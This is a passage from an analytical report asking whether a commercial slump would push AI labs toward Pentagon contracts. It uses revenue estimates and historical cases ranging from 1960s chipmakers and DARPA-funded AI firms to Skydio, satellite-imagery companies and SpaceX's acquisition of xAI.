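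| Annual revenue before the slump | Loss of 30% | Share of the loss that $100 million a year replaces | Defense dependence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67.8 billion | $20.3 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | $15 billion | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| $5 billion | $1.5 billion | 7% | 3% |
| $500 million | $150 million | 67% | 22% |

A lab with $500 million in revenue could replace two thirds of its loss with one agreement. The Pentagon would then provide more than a fifth of its income, and the lab would find it hard to refuse a request to loosen its usage policy. The same agreement would add very little to Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue. If a lab of their size changed its rules for the military during a slump, political pressure or the hope of a rescue would explain the change better than the income from a single agreement.

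The table assumes that the Pentagon pays up to the ceiling. If it paid only the $2 million on record for OpenAI's agreement in March, the smallest lab would replace about 1% of its loss. The amounts are also revenue rather than profit, and the smallest lab would have to pay for clearances and approved servers out of its $100 million.

Small labs can win military work. In spring 2026, Reflection AI, a relatively new company with few commercial customers, signed an agreement with the Pentagon to put AI on classified networks, as did Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Pentagon has released little detail about these agreements, so it isn't clear how much Reflection AI will earn, but companies like it would have the most to gain from military work.

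If funding fell, a lab would need other money to cover its operating losses. OpenAI's are running at $54 billion a year. The entire $5.8 billion would cover about five and a half weeks of those losses, and $100 million a year would cover less than a day. A defense contract could help OpenAI with its investors only by persuading them that other, much larger sales would follow. For a small lab that needs $50 million to survive until its next funding round, one contract might be enough.

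### Could the government spend more?

The Pentagon could in principle spend much more on AI than it does. Replacing one lab's $20.3 billion of lost sales would take about 2% of its budget, and governments have found larger sums in emergencies. But the lab would then receive more each year than the Pentagon committed through all 7,400 of its "other transaction" agreements in 2024.

A bigger AI budget also wouldn't go mainly to labs. The military needs drones, sensors, networks and contractors to connect them, and it can buy models from several competing suppliers. To replace a particular lab's lost revenue, the AI budget would have to grow by about $200 billion if the lab received a tenth of the new money, and by about $41 billion even if it received half. A large increase could still transform the finances of small labs and specialist defense companies, but it would come too slowly to offset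 a sudden fall in sales.

The government would help a large lab much more by paying for data centers directly. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. If the government took over 30% of that bill, Anthropic would save about $21 billion, slightly more than it would lose in the imagined slump. A loan guarantee could be cheaper for the government, since it would pay only if the borrower defaulted. Public support for computing could therefore be large enough to offset a commercial downturn at a leading lab, unlike defense contracts at anything near their present scale.

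The politics of late 2026 make such support hard to arrange. Bomey reports that voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centers in the November elections, and the party that won Congress wants to slow construction. Borrowing is also expensive for the government, which was paying about 5% on ten-year debt in early December. And the administration is still fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

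A crisis could change these attitudes, as crises have before, but labs might not like the terms. Anthropic's prospectus names nationalization as a risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A government that paid for a lab's data centers might want priority in using them. The military could then gain considerable influence over a lab that had never sought a large defense contract.

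### Military money outside the public records

Public records leave out some military spending on AI, including all classified contracts. The Bulletin reports that other transaction agreements are also missing from USAspending, the main public database of government contracts. It also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

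Other sales appear under a different company's name. When the Army uses Claude through Palantir's software, the public record may show a payment to Palantir and none to Anthropic. The same can happen when a military office buys a model through its existing contract with a cloud company. A lab's published revenue doesn't show how much came from defense either, because the total may combine military and commercial sales made through cloud companies.

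Unreported defense spending would have to be very large to change the result for the biggest labs. Even if it doubled the nine companies' total to $11.6 billion, and one lab received that entire total, the money would replace only 57% of $20.3 billion in lost revenue. The records are least reliable for small labs, because a single unreported contract could determine whether a lab with $500 million in revenue survives.

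Anthropic's lawsuit offers a check that doesn't depend on government databases. Rao, the company's chief financial officer, said hundreds of millions of dollars in defense revenue were at risk. Even if that meant $900 million, it would have been less than 3% of the $33.2 billion in revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. Rao could see sales through partners that outsiders can't, but he was speaking early in the year, before Anthropic's sales grew sharply, and he was describing only one lab. OpenAI and Google have since signed their agreements for classified networks, and they could be earning considerably more from the military than their 2025 contracts suggest.

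## Historical cases, 1950s to 1990s: chips, supercomputers and early AI

No leading AI lab has yet had a long fall in sales, so evidence of what one would do has to come from other companies. Chipmakers, AI start-ups and a supercomputer company all sold to the Pentagon between the 1950s and the 1990s, and several ran short of money during that time. The relevant facts about each are whether commercial demand was weak, whether military demand made up for it, how much the company came to depend on military revenue, and what happened when that revenue fell.

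### Chips: a first customer

In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working integrated circuit, a whole electronic circuit on one piece of semiconductor. He had no government funding, but he knew the armed services wanted smaller and more reliable electronics. Private buyers were skeptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use integrated circuits in its System/360 computers.

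Two government decisions got integrated circuits into large-scale production, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). In 1962 NASA chose them for the prototype guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and soon afterward the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. For the next two years, the government bought almost every integrated circuit made in the US.

| Year | US shipments of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Government share |
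|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The figures cover all federal buyers, including NASA, so the military's share was smaller. The government figures for the first three years are estimates.

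Commercial demand for chips barely existed in 1962, so the military was a first customer for chipmakers, not a replacement for lost ones. It paid high prices for early chips, paid suppliers while work was still in progress, and gave them detailed reports on how their chips performed. As companies made more chips, they learned to make them cheaply. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that many components had cost over $100, but that industrial customers could by then buy some circuits for a dollar.

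Chipmakers became less dependent on the government because private sales of integrated circuits grew faster than federal purchases, which also rose every year. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, estimated that about $100 million of research and development grew out of an initial $2 million of government money. Fairchild was a leading supplier to the government, so Noyce had reason to speak well of its role. But Slomovic also finds that the high prices the government paid for early chips justified companies' first investments.

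### Two slumps in chip sales

The 1970s are a better test of whether military demand can replace commercial demand, because by then the chip industry had commercial customers to lose. In Slomovic's yearly figures for semiconductors of all kinds, sales fell in both 1970 and 1975.

In 1970, sales to private customers fell by $148 million, from $1,210 million to $1,062 million. Government purchases rose by $28 million, which offset 19% of the loss. In 1975, private sales fell by $810 million, or 23%, and the slump was made slightly worse by a $105 million, or 31%, fall in government purchases.

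These totals show that government buying did not reliably rise when private buying fell. A chipmaker that counted on such a rise in 1975 would not have seen one. The totals can't show whether individual companies sought military work when their other customers left, and a few may have found enough to survive.

By then many chipmakers had lost interest in the military anyway. The government bought 48% of American semiconductors in 1960 but only 6% in 1973. Military chips had to withstand extreme temperatures and radiation and pass strict reliability tests. A supplier also had to keep making the same chip for as long as the weapon stayed in service, usually far longer than a commercial product lasted. The size of orders was also hard to predict.

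The Pentagon had increasing difficulty getting the latest chips, and in 1979 it started a program to develop better ones for its own use. Intel refused to join, partly because security rules might have limited what it could sell elsewhere. The defense suppliers that did join invested about $300 million of their own money, and Slomovic thinks they probably hoped to recover it through sales in the larger commercial market.

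When Japanese competitors began taking their customers in the 1980s, American chipmakers turned to Washington mainly for trade protection and research funding rather than defense contracts. They won a trade agreement that restricted Japanese chip sales, and they formed a research consortium, Sematech, to which the government contributed $100 million a year and the companies $150 million. This suggests that a struggling industry may want government support more than it wants military customers.

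### AI research and the conditions on military money

Early AI research had almost no commercial customers. It depended on the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for most of the work at university laboratories such as MIT's, Stanford's and Carnegie Mellon's. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of what followed. DARPA commissioned the history and later stopped funding it. Roland and Shiman saw more of the agency's records than most outsiders could, but never all of them.

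Congress included the Mansfield Amendment in its defense legislation for fiscal 1970, barring the Pentagon from paying for basic research that had no direct military purpose. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policy changes it had made to comply. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, went further. He wanted every project to have definite products and deadlines, and he cut funding for speech recognition when researchers missed their targets. DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research at the start of the 1970s and 42% by fiscal 1980.

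In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s. He disputes popular histories, which often call this period the first "AI winter", a time when funding and interest collapsed. If he is right, the military's new conditions changed what researchers worked on more than they reduced their number. A lab that depended on the Pentagon could likewise have its research redirected without losing income.

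DARPA's next big AI program, Strategic Computing, began in a boom. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the program, which aimed to produce intelligent machines by developing chips, computers and AI software together. DARPA chose three demonstrations to interest the armed services. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them as robotic vehicles for the Army, battle-management software for the Navy, and a computerized assistant for Air Force pilots. DARPA's yearly spending on AI rose from $14 million to $44 million.

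A commercial slump had nothing to do with this increase. Computer technology was improving quickly, Japan had announced a rival program, and the Reagan administration was expanding the military. Investors were also putting money into AI start-ups, particularly those selling expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, such as a chemist's rules for identifying a molecule.

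### IntelliCorp and Teknowledge

One of these start-ups did turn to the military when its sales were weak. IntelliGenetics began in 1980 by selling biologists access to an expert system for planning gene-cloning experiments. By 1983 sales were sluggish, so the company developed a general tool for building expert systems. The tool reached the market just as the company was running out of money. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist on its board, suggested applying to Strategic Computing. The company changed its name to IntelliCorp, to sound more like a computer business, and in 1984 won a DARPA contract worth about $1.3 million. A second order brought another $2.8 million from 1985 to 1989.

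Teknowledge, another Feigenbaum company, earned most of its income from consulting. Its sales had not fallen, but it lacked the capital to develop a product with a large market. DARPA initially budgeted $1.8 million over two years for Teknowledge to build an expert-system tool, and in 1986 the program's manager requested $5.4 million to continue the work.

For a few years DARPA's money supported these companies, as Chatham House's forecast expects defense contracts to support AI labs. In the second half of the 1980s, the commercial AI market collapsed. Expert systems had disappointed many customers, and ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to replace Lisp machines, the specialized computers that ran much AI software. Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, when the companies most needed a steady customer.

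Schwartz had argued that expert systems worked through clever programming for narrow tasks and had revealed no general principles of intelligence. On his first trip to the West Coast, he gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. He let the existing contracts run with reduced funding and told both companies to expect no money for their tools after fiscal 1990.

Strategic Computing therefore softened the collapse for two companies for up to three years, but it didn't rescue the market. Businesses and DARPA became disappointed with expert systems at about the same time. An Army unit's need for supplies may not depend on the business cycle, but military officials see the same test results as everyone else and can lose faith in a technology when its commercial customers do. Defense work would protect an AI lab much better from a recession or a credit crisis than from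 evidence that its models don't work as promised.

Both companies survived while most similar start-ups failed, but they credited this to paying attention to commercial customers. The military contract had sometimes made that harder. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main corporate investors, wanted its expert systems in the programming language C. Teknowledge had written its DARPA tool in Lisp, and its second contract didn't let it spend the money on translating the tool into C. But Teknowledge's engineers also gained experience and contacts that the company couldn't otherwise have afforded, which helped when it went back to consulting.

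Other businesses responded to the collapse by renaming their products, which cost far less than finding a military customer. According to Nextgov, companies avoided the term "artificial intelligence" through the 1990s and sold "software agents" or "rule-based automation" instead.

When DARPA lost interest in expert systems, it shifted its computer spending toward supercomputers for scientific problems such as modeling the climate. Its budget for high-performance computing was growing and reached $275 million in fiscal 1993, but a company that sold AI software couldn't count on a share of it. One supplier did manage to follow DARPA from AI to scientific computing.

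### Thinking Machines

Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, designed a computer with 64,000 simple processors working at once, which he hoped would be good at AI. In 1983 he and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines to build it. They raised $16 million from private investors and then received a $4.5 million DARPA contract in 1984, according to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995).

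The first model cost about $5 million, which few AI laboratories could afford. Scientists in other fields didn't want it because it couldn't run Fortran, their usual programming language. Taubes counts seven sales, most of which DARPA subsidized. Roland and Shiman count a dozen, about half of them to DARPA itself. Both accounts describe a company that never found commercial demand, rather than one that lost it. Thinking Machines resembled the chipmakers of 1962 in that respect, but its prices didn't fall far enough to open a large private market.

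By 1991 DARPA had subsidized the sale of about 24 machines, sometimes paying the whole price. The subsidies came to $55 million, or 20% of all the revenue the company had ever earned. The company probably depended on defense money for more than that share, because DARPA also paid it to develop new models, including an initial $12 million for a much faster one. Businesses bought only about a tenth of its machines.

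The subsidies gave Thinking Machines little reason to look for other customers. American Express had bought two machines, and analysts expected businesses to want computers that could search their sales records. The company discussed setting up a group to serve business customers but didn't do so. One of its research directors, Lew Tucker, told Taubes, "Our charter was to build an interesting machine."

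DARPA's support also caused problems for other companies. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993) found that DARPA had helped place 44 Intel systems and 24 Thinking Machines systems in laboratories, but had not arranged any major purchase of new machines from their main rivals at the time. Researchers used the machines that were easiest to get and had less chance to test other designs. The founder of one rival, Kendall Square Research, complained that "vendors handed money by the government have no interest in solving customers' problems". He was a competitor, but what happened inside Thinking Machines supports his complaint.

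In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the subsidies, and the embarrassed Bush administration ended them. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and $20 million in 1993, and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. The loss of military money does not fully explain the failure, since revenue reached a record $92 million in 1992, after the subsidized sales had stopped. High costs and poor decisions also contributed much to it. A new model arrived late and was at first slower than the old one. The company had also signed a ten-year lease at about $37 a square foot, when the software company Lotus was paying $8 almost across the street.

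Taubes blames the company's managers and rejects the popular explanation that cuts at the end of the Cold War ruined a great company. Roland and Shiman list both the end of the Cold War and too much dependence on DARPA among several possible causes. These explanations are compatible, because DARPA's money let the managers put off hard choices for years, and when it ended they had little time to make them.

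The lease also made the company harder to rescue once it was in trouble. Sun and IBM were interested in a partnership, but neither wanted to take on the company's debts, which included $36 million in future rent. An AI lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could struggle to find a rescuer in the same way. Intel could survive a change in DARPA's plans far more easily because it had a large chip business behind its supercomputers, much as Google DeepMind has Alphabet.

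### When defense spending fell

The end of the Cold War pushed companies in the opposite direction, as those that depended on the military lost their main customer. In 1990, the defense contractors in Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, were still large. Heinrich (2002) lists Lockheed's missile and space business with $5.1 billion in defense sales and 20,000 local employees, and Ford Aerospace with $1.2 billion and 7,000.

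In the fall of 1993, William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen defense executives to a dinner at the Pentagon that became known as the "Last Supper". He told them that the defense cuts would last, and later described the situation as a "new low plateau". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, about two decades of mergers reduced the industry from more than 75 companies to five large ones, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract obligations.

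The industry mainly responded by merging, although some of these contractors had been trying to find commercial uses for military technology since the 1980s, as the suppliers in the Pentagon's chip program did. That so few switched to civilian products suggests that companies can't easily move to whichever customers have money. A company that builds missiles has engineers, accounting systems and sales staff suited to one customer, and it can't quickly use them to sell to the public. AI labs would have a similar problem in reverse, though a smaller one, because the same model can serve an insurance company and an army with far less change than a missile factory would need to make civilian products.

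Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, dates the split between the Pentagon and commercial innovators to Perry's dinner, but it appears to have started much earlier. Private customers were already buying 94% of American semiconductors twenty years before the dinner, and the Pentagon was struggling to get the best chips by the late 1970s. The growth of commercial markets caused the split, though defense cuts may have widened it. The AI labs' commercial market is also growing quickly, and it would have to shrink a great deal before the military became an important customer.

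### How far the cases apply to AI labs

IntelliCorp's case shows that a technology company with weak sales can turn to the military and survive. One case can't show how often companies do this, or whether the slump caused IntelliCorp's decision. DARPA had just started a billion-dollar program and was inviting proposals, so IntelliCorp might have applied even if its sales had been good. The company had also planned to keep developing its product in any case.

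The choice of cases also biases the evidence toward military work. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge appear in a history of DARPA because they won DARPA contracts. There was no reason for that history to cover start-ups that responded to the same slump by firing staff, finding a buyer or closing. Judging how common the turn to defense was would require a list of all AI companies in 1987, including the ones that failed, and a record of what each one did. The semiconductor figures avoid this problem because they cover the whole industry, but they don't show companies' motives.

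Today's leading labs are also far larger than these companies. Anthropic's sales averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the whole extra $1 billion for Strategic Computing would equal about five and a half days of sales. Tripling that $1 billion to allow generously for inflation would bring it to about 16 days.

Today's AI labs also have different sources of funding. In the 1960s the government paid for about half of all American computer research, and DARPA could decide which areas of AI grew. Private investors and commercial customers now fund the most advanced models, and the Pentagon buys the results. The leading labs are therefore more like the chipmakers of the 1970s, which had a large private market and could ignore military orders, than those of 1962.

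A small lab with few customers is more like IntelliCorp or Thinking Machines. It could win enough military work to survive, and it might then design its models for the Pentagon and neglect other buyers. If officials later changed their minds about the technology, as Schwartz did, the lab could lose its main customer and have no other to replace it.

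## Historical cases since 2000: the dot-com crash, drones, satellites and venture capital

The dot-com crash counts against the idea that a slump pushes technology companies toward defense work. After March 2000, internet companies lost customers and investors almost at the same time, which would be close to the worst case for today's AI labs. Yet few of the companies that came next looked for military work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the founders of social networks and cloud computing businesses were making too much money from consumers and other companies to want it.

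Many of the companies that failed in the dot-com crash had nothing a military would buy. Pets.com sold pet supplies, and Kozmo delivered ice cream and video games. The military already uses AI labs' products, so the crash is weak evidence about whether a struggling lab would try to sell to the Pentagon. It is better evidence about how long a downturn might tempt a lab to do so. Google went public in 2004, only two years after the stock market's low point, and by then a young internet company could again find investors and advertisers.

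The Pentagon wasn't an easy customer either. In a speech on September 10, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that its rules were so burdensome that many businesses had "simply chosen not to do business" with it. Military spending rose steeply after the terrorist attacks the next day, but the new money went to immediate problems, such as armored vehicles that could survive roadside bombs and better Reaper drones. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former director at In-Q-Tel, told the Bulletin that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took a huge share of the defense budget. A web company in trouble in 2002 would have gained little from the spending increase, and an AI lab might gain little from a future increase that went mostly to missiles.

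### Palantir, the exception

In-Q-Tel, where Dumbacher worked, invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The CIA set it up in 1999, near the peak of the internet boom, so it can't have been a response to the crash. It put about $2 million into Palantir, which Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded in 2003 to make software for searching large amounts of data. That amount could help launch a start-up, but it was small for OpenAI, to which the Pentagon committed almost exactly the same sum at signing in 2025.

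Palantir's founders wanted government work from the beginning and did not turn to the military for lack of other customers. One of them, Alex Karp, has criticized his generation of founders for building photo-sharing apps instead. The September 2001 attacks had also made intelligence agencies eager for better ways to search their data.

Palantir was doing business with national security agencies by 2008 and sold shares to the public in 2020, but it did not become profitable until 2022, nineteen years after its founding. The Pentagon has since made Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps analysts identify targets, a program of record. Investors covered Palantir's losses until it became profitable, but a lab that turned to defense because its investors were leaving could not rely on them for that long.

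### Skydio leaves the consumer market

Skydio, a California drone maker, looks more like the company the forecasters have in mind. It began selling a self-flying camera drone to consumers in 2018 and a second model in 2019. Neither came close to the sales volumes of DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Skydio stopped selling to consumers in August 2023.

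The company's chief executive, Adam Bry, gave a more positive reason. In *Skydio to Sunset Consumer Drone Offerings*, Bry (2023) wrote that the company's work for more than 1,500 business and public-sector customers had become so compelling that it needed "our full focus and attention". He listed public safety, transport, energy, construction and defense, and didn't mention disappointing sales. Companies rarely advertise that a product has failed, so we can infer little from this omission.

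Skydio's military work began well before it left the consumer market. Defense Daily's *Drone Startup Skydio Raises $100 Million* reported in 2020 that the company had contracts with the Army and the Air Force while it was still selling drones for recreation. Inside Defense reported in 2021 that the Army had kept Skydio in a program to develop a small reconnaissance drone, under the prototype phase of an other transaction agreement. The Army chose Skydio for the resulting program of record in 2022 and again in 2025. Skydio had thus moved from a prototype to a lasting program, as the imaginary lab Tern was still hoping to do.

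Skydio also had money when it dropped consumer drones. It had raised $230 million six months earlier, in February 2023, according to Sacra's *Skydio*, a profile by a private research firm. Weak consumer sales probably explain why it gave up that product, but they don't explain its move into military sales, which began years earlier, while it still hoped to succeed with consumers.

Defense has since become a large part of the business. Sacra estimates that Skydio's revenue rose from just over $100 million in 2023 to $180 million in 2024, and that more than half of its $1.2 billion in bookings came from defense. Bookings are orders that may take years to deliver, so the military's share of yearly revenue could be quite different. Skydio is private and doesn't have to publish figures showing how much its dependence on defense grew after 2023. In 2026 the Army placed a single order worth more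 than $52 million, about half of Skydio's estimated 2023 revenue.

Government restrictions on DJI are a strong alternative explanation for this growth. In December 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that Skydio spent years lobbying for further limits, and that in December 2025 federal regulators blocked approval of new DJI equipment. DJI estimates that this will cost it about $1.56 billion in US revenue in 2026. The 2025 ban came too late to explain Skydio's exit from consumer sales, but the earlier restrictions had already made police departments and the military look for an American supplier. The US government could similarly help a struggling AI lab by banning Chinese models, without giving the lab a defense contract.

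The same article reports that Bry backed away from an earlier promise about weapons and called drawing red lines "dangerously misguided". We would expect this if military customers had become important enough to change Skydio's rules. But Skydio was not in distress. Two months earlier, in *Strong Business, Bigger Mission, New Capital*, Bry had described hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue and a shrinking need for outside money. Dependence on military customers may therefore loosen a company's limits even when business is good. Bry may instead have changed his mind about armed drones because of the war in Ukraine, as many people did.

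### Satellite pictures and car factories

Commercial weakness mattered more in the satellite-imagery business. Space Imaging launched the first high-resolution commercial imaging satellite in 1999, and the industry hoped to sell images to farmers, insurers and town planners. Private sales fell short, and Space Imaging's competitor Orbimage filed for bankruptcy protection in April 2002.

Contracts from the Pentagon's mapping agency then determined which companies survived. In 2003 and 2004 the agency awarded DigitalGlobe and Orbimage contracts worth about $500 million each, which helped them pay for new satellites. Space Imaging won neither contract and sold itself to Orbimage, which renamed itself GeoEye. In 2012 the agency cut GeoEye's funding, and within a year GeoEye had merged into DigitalGlobe. Government money made up for the missing private customers for almost a decade, but it left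 the companies dependent on one agency's budget.

These companies had always expected the government to buy some of their images, and two wars had increased its need for them. Under an April 2003 White House policy, agencies also had to rely on commercial imagery as far as practical. Military demand might have grown just as much if farmers had bought plenty of images, but the companies would have needed it less.

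European carmakers are a more recent example. Volkswagen plans to stop making cars at its Osnabrück factory in 2027, and in March 2025 the head of the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall said the site would be suitable for military production. Rheinmetall, which also makes car parts, had already announced that it would switch two of its own German parts factories mainly to defense work. In June 2025 Renault confirmed that the French defense ministry had approached the company about making drones.

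The weak car market freed factories and workers, but it didn't create the military orders. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double the figure a decade earlier, according to Chatham House. Rheinmetall had made weapons for more than a century, and the government made the first approach to Renault. A car company with neither advantage would find the switch much harder. The same probably holds for AI labs, where a slump would free computers and engineers but would not make the Pentagon want more of them.

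### Why SpaceX bought xAI

xAI is the one leading lab that has become part of a large defense contractor. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it bought his social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought both in February 2026. SpaceX launches most of the country's national security satellites. It carried out 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main military program in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). It also sells Starshield, a satellite network for government users that can track targets and warn of missile launches.

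xAI was certainly weak commercially. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put its run-rate revenue before the merger below $1 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each earning many times as much. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that much of the revenue xAI and X did have came from Musk's other businesses. The two together brought in $3.2 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Even in early 2026 their quarterly revenue was about a third less than Twitter, as X used to be called, had once earned alone, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out.

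An xAI investor quoted in Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) described the deal as a rescue, saying "there wasn't a choice, he couldn't leave xAI alone." Semafor also cites a Financial Times report that xAI was using up $1 billion a month. Tamsut's *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026) reports that the companies gave a different reason: Musk wanted to build data centers in space, which would need SpaceX's rockets. The investor benefited from the merger and had no reason to flatter xAI, so his account is fairly credible. But the space plan was real too, since SpaceX applied to launch a million data-center satellites.

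xAI needed a richer parent because its sales were weak, and that parent was SpaceX because the two companies had common ownership. Musk had already used xAI to absorb X, a social network with little or no defense business, so he didn't need military customers as a reason to combine his companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes in the combined company after the offering. An unrelated defense contractor buying xAI would have been much better evidence for the hypothesis.

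Government revenue was also too small to have been the main attraction. About a fifth of the combined company's $18.7 billion in 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion, came from federal agencies, including NASA. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year and spent another $12.7 billion on equipment, mostly for computing. All of SpaceX's government revenue, before paying for any rockets, would have covered only about a fifth of that $19.1 billion. SpaceX had more to offer through Starlink, its satellite internet service, which brought in most of its communications division's $4.4 billion operating profit, and through a planned share offering that was expected to raise about $75 billion.

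The merger changed xAI's dependence on defense. xAI, already a military supplier, became part of a company that earned about 20% of its revenue from the government. The merger also lowered that share for SpaceX. If xAI and X earned almost nothing from federal agencies, SpaceX's share without them would have been about 24%.

SpaceX's AI division, whose own models sold poorly, then found a much larger source of income in renting out its computers. This fits the hypothesis even less well. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, overtaking Starlink's. Its tenants include Google and Anthropic, a competitor whose models sold well. At its full rate, Anthropic's deal alone would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the division's third-quarter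 revenue.

In an industry-wide slump, SpaceX would have trouble finding tenants, which would make the Pentagon more attractive to xAI. SpaceX already has the necessary clearances and military contacts.

SpaceX has also warned investors in its prospectus that, to meet its goals for computing in orbit, it may sometimes launch its own satellites instead of taking on additional government contracts. A company that expected the Pentagon to make up for weak AI sales would be unlikely to plan this way. But SpaceX wrote the prospectus while investors were eager for AI, and it could easily change its priorities if they lost interest.

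### Where the investors went

Investors can respond to a slump faster than companies because they can put new money elsewhere. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies, had an excellent year in 2021. Then interest rates rose, and US venture investment roughly halved by 2023. Defense start-ups fared better over the same period, which might suggest that investors were leaving weak markets for a safer one.

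It is hard to tell from timing alone how much of investors' renewed interest in defense came from the slump and how much from the war in Ukraine, because Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, just as the slump was starting. The war increased military budgets and showed how useful cheap drones and commercial satellites could be. Chatham House calls it a major factor in the renewed interest.

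The recovery in general technology investment is a better test of whether investors went into defense mainly to escape weak markets. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) reports that venture deals in defense technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, when investors were also pouring money into AI labs. Investors who were escaping weak markets should have lost interest in defense once AI was booming, so the increase suggests that war and rising budgets attracted them more than weak markets elsewhere drove them away.

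The size of the increase is uncertain because analysts disagree about what counts as defense technology. Venture-backed defense start-ups in the US and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, according to one estimate cited by Chatham House. That is less than a sixth of Phenomenal World's total, though investment roughly doubled by both measures. Broader totals may include companies that sell mostly to civilians, such as rocket makers, which would make the move into defense look larger than it was.

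The stated reasons for investing also point to war. In March 2026, Shield AI, which makes AI-powered drones, raised $1.5 billion in a round that more than doubled its valuation, to $12.7 billion. Its co-founder Brandon Tseng told Fortune (2026) that global conflicts were showing governments and investors the need to modernize their militaries. Tseng had reason to say this because he was selling both drones and shares. But he also forecast revenue growth of more than 80% for the year, which would be a good enough reason to invest even if other markets were healthy.

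Many investors also dropped rules against investing in defense. In the 2010s, funds that followed ethical guidelines often excluded arms makers along with tobacco and gambling companies. The invasion of Ukraine led many to reconsider, particularly in Europe, where Chatham House counts at least five new specialist defense venture funds in 2025, for a total of 13. In June 2025 the asset manager BlackRock announced a fund that invests in European defense companies, citing steady interest from clients. After such a rule is dropped, money can flow into defense for several years as funds build up their holdings, whatever is happening to AI.

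Phenomenal World gives more weight to economic weakness. It argues that investors are searching for reliable returns in stagnant economies, and that technology companies want military contracts as a hedge against disappointing profits from AI. Its evidence includes a 2025 MIT study that found 95% of organizations were getting no return on their generative AI spending. But that study was about customers' returns, not the labs' sales, and customers kept buying. You and Bye estimate that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Companies may still want military contracts as a hedge, since they can prepare for a downturn while sales are growing.

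It is too early to tell whether the fall in AI shares in November 2026 has sent more money into defense. Investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares that month, well above even the larger estimate of defense venture deals for all of 2025. Axon, which sells body cameras and other equipment to police, announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio on November 5, before the sell-off, so that deal was not a response to it. Most of the money goes to existing shareholders and employees, and the partnership covers police drones and excludes military sales.

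A clearer sign would be defense funding rising for several quarters while AI funding fell and military budgets stayed flat. Investors haven't faced that combination, because military budgets have been growing since 2022.

In these cases, most companies that had both weak commercial sales and military work already had military customers, or had planned for them, before their other sales disappointed. This is consistent with the high cost of entering the military market, which the four leading labs with 2025 agreements have already entered.

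| Case | Commercial shock | Military turn | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies after 2000 | Lost customers and investors | Rare | Many had nothing the military wanted |
| Palantir | None | From its founding in 2003 | Founders' convictions and demand after the 2001 attacks |
| Satellite imagery | Private sales disappointed | Large contracts in 2003 and 2004 | Two wars and a new government policy |
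| Skydio | Consumer drones sold poorly | Under way by 2020, larger after 2023 | Restrictions on Chinese drones |
| European car plants | Weak car market | Some conversions and talks since 2025 | European rearmament |
| xAI | Low revenue and heavy losses | Pentagon agreement in 2025, SpaceX merger in 2026 | Musk controlled both companies |
| Venture investors | Funding slump after 2021 | Sharp rise in defense deals by 2025 | War in Ukraine and looser ethical rules |

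## Statistical studies of firms that sell to governments

Company histories can't show how often firms turn to the government in a slump, or how those firms would have done without government sales. Economists have tried to measure how selling to governments affects firms by comparing large groups of companies that did so with similar companies that didn't. Most of these studies cover all government purchases, not only military ones.

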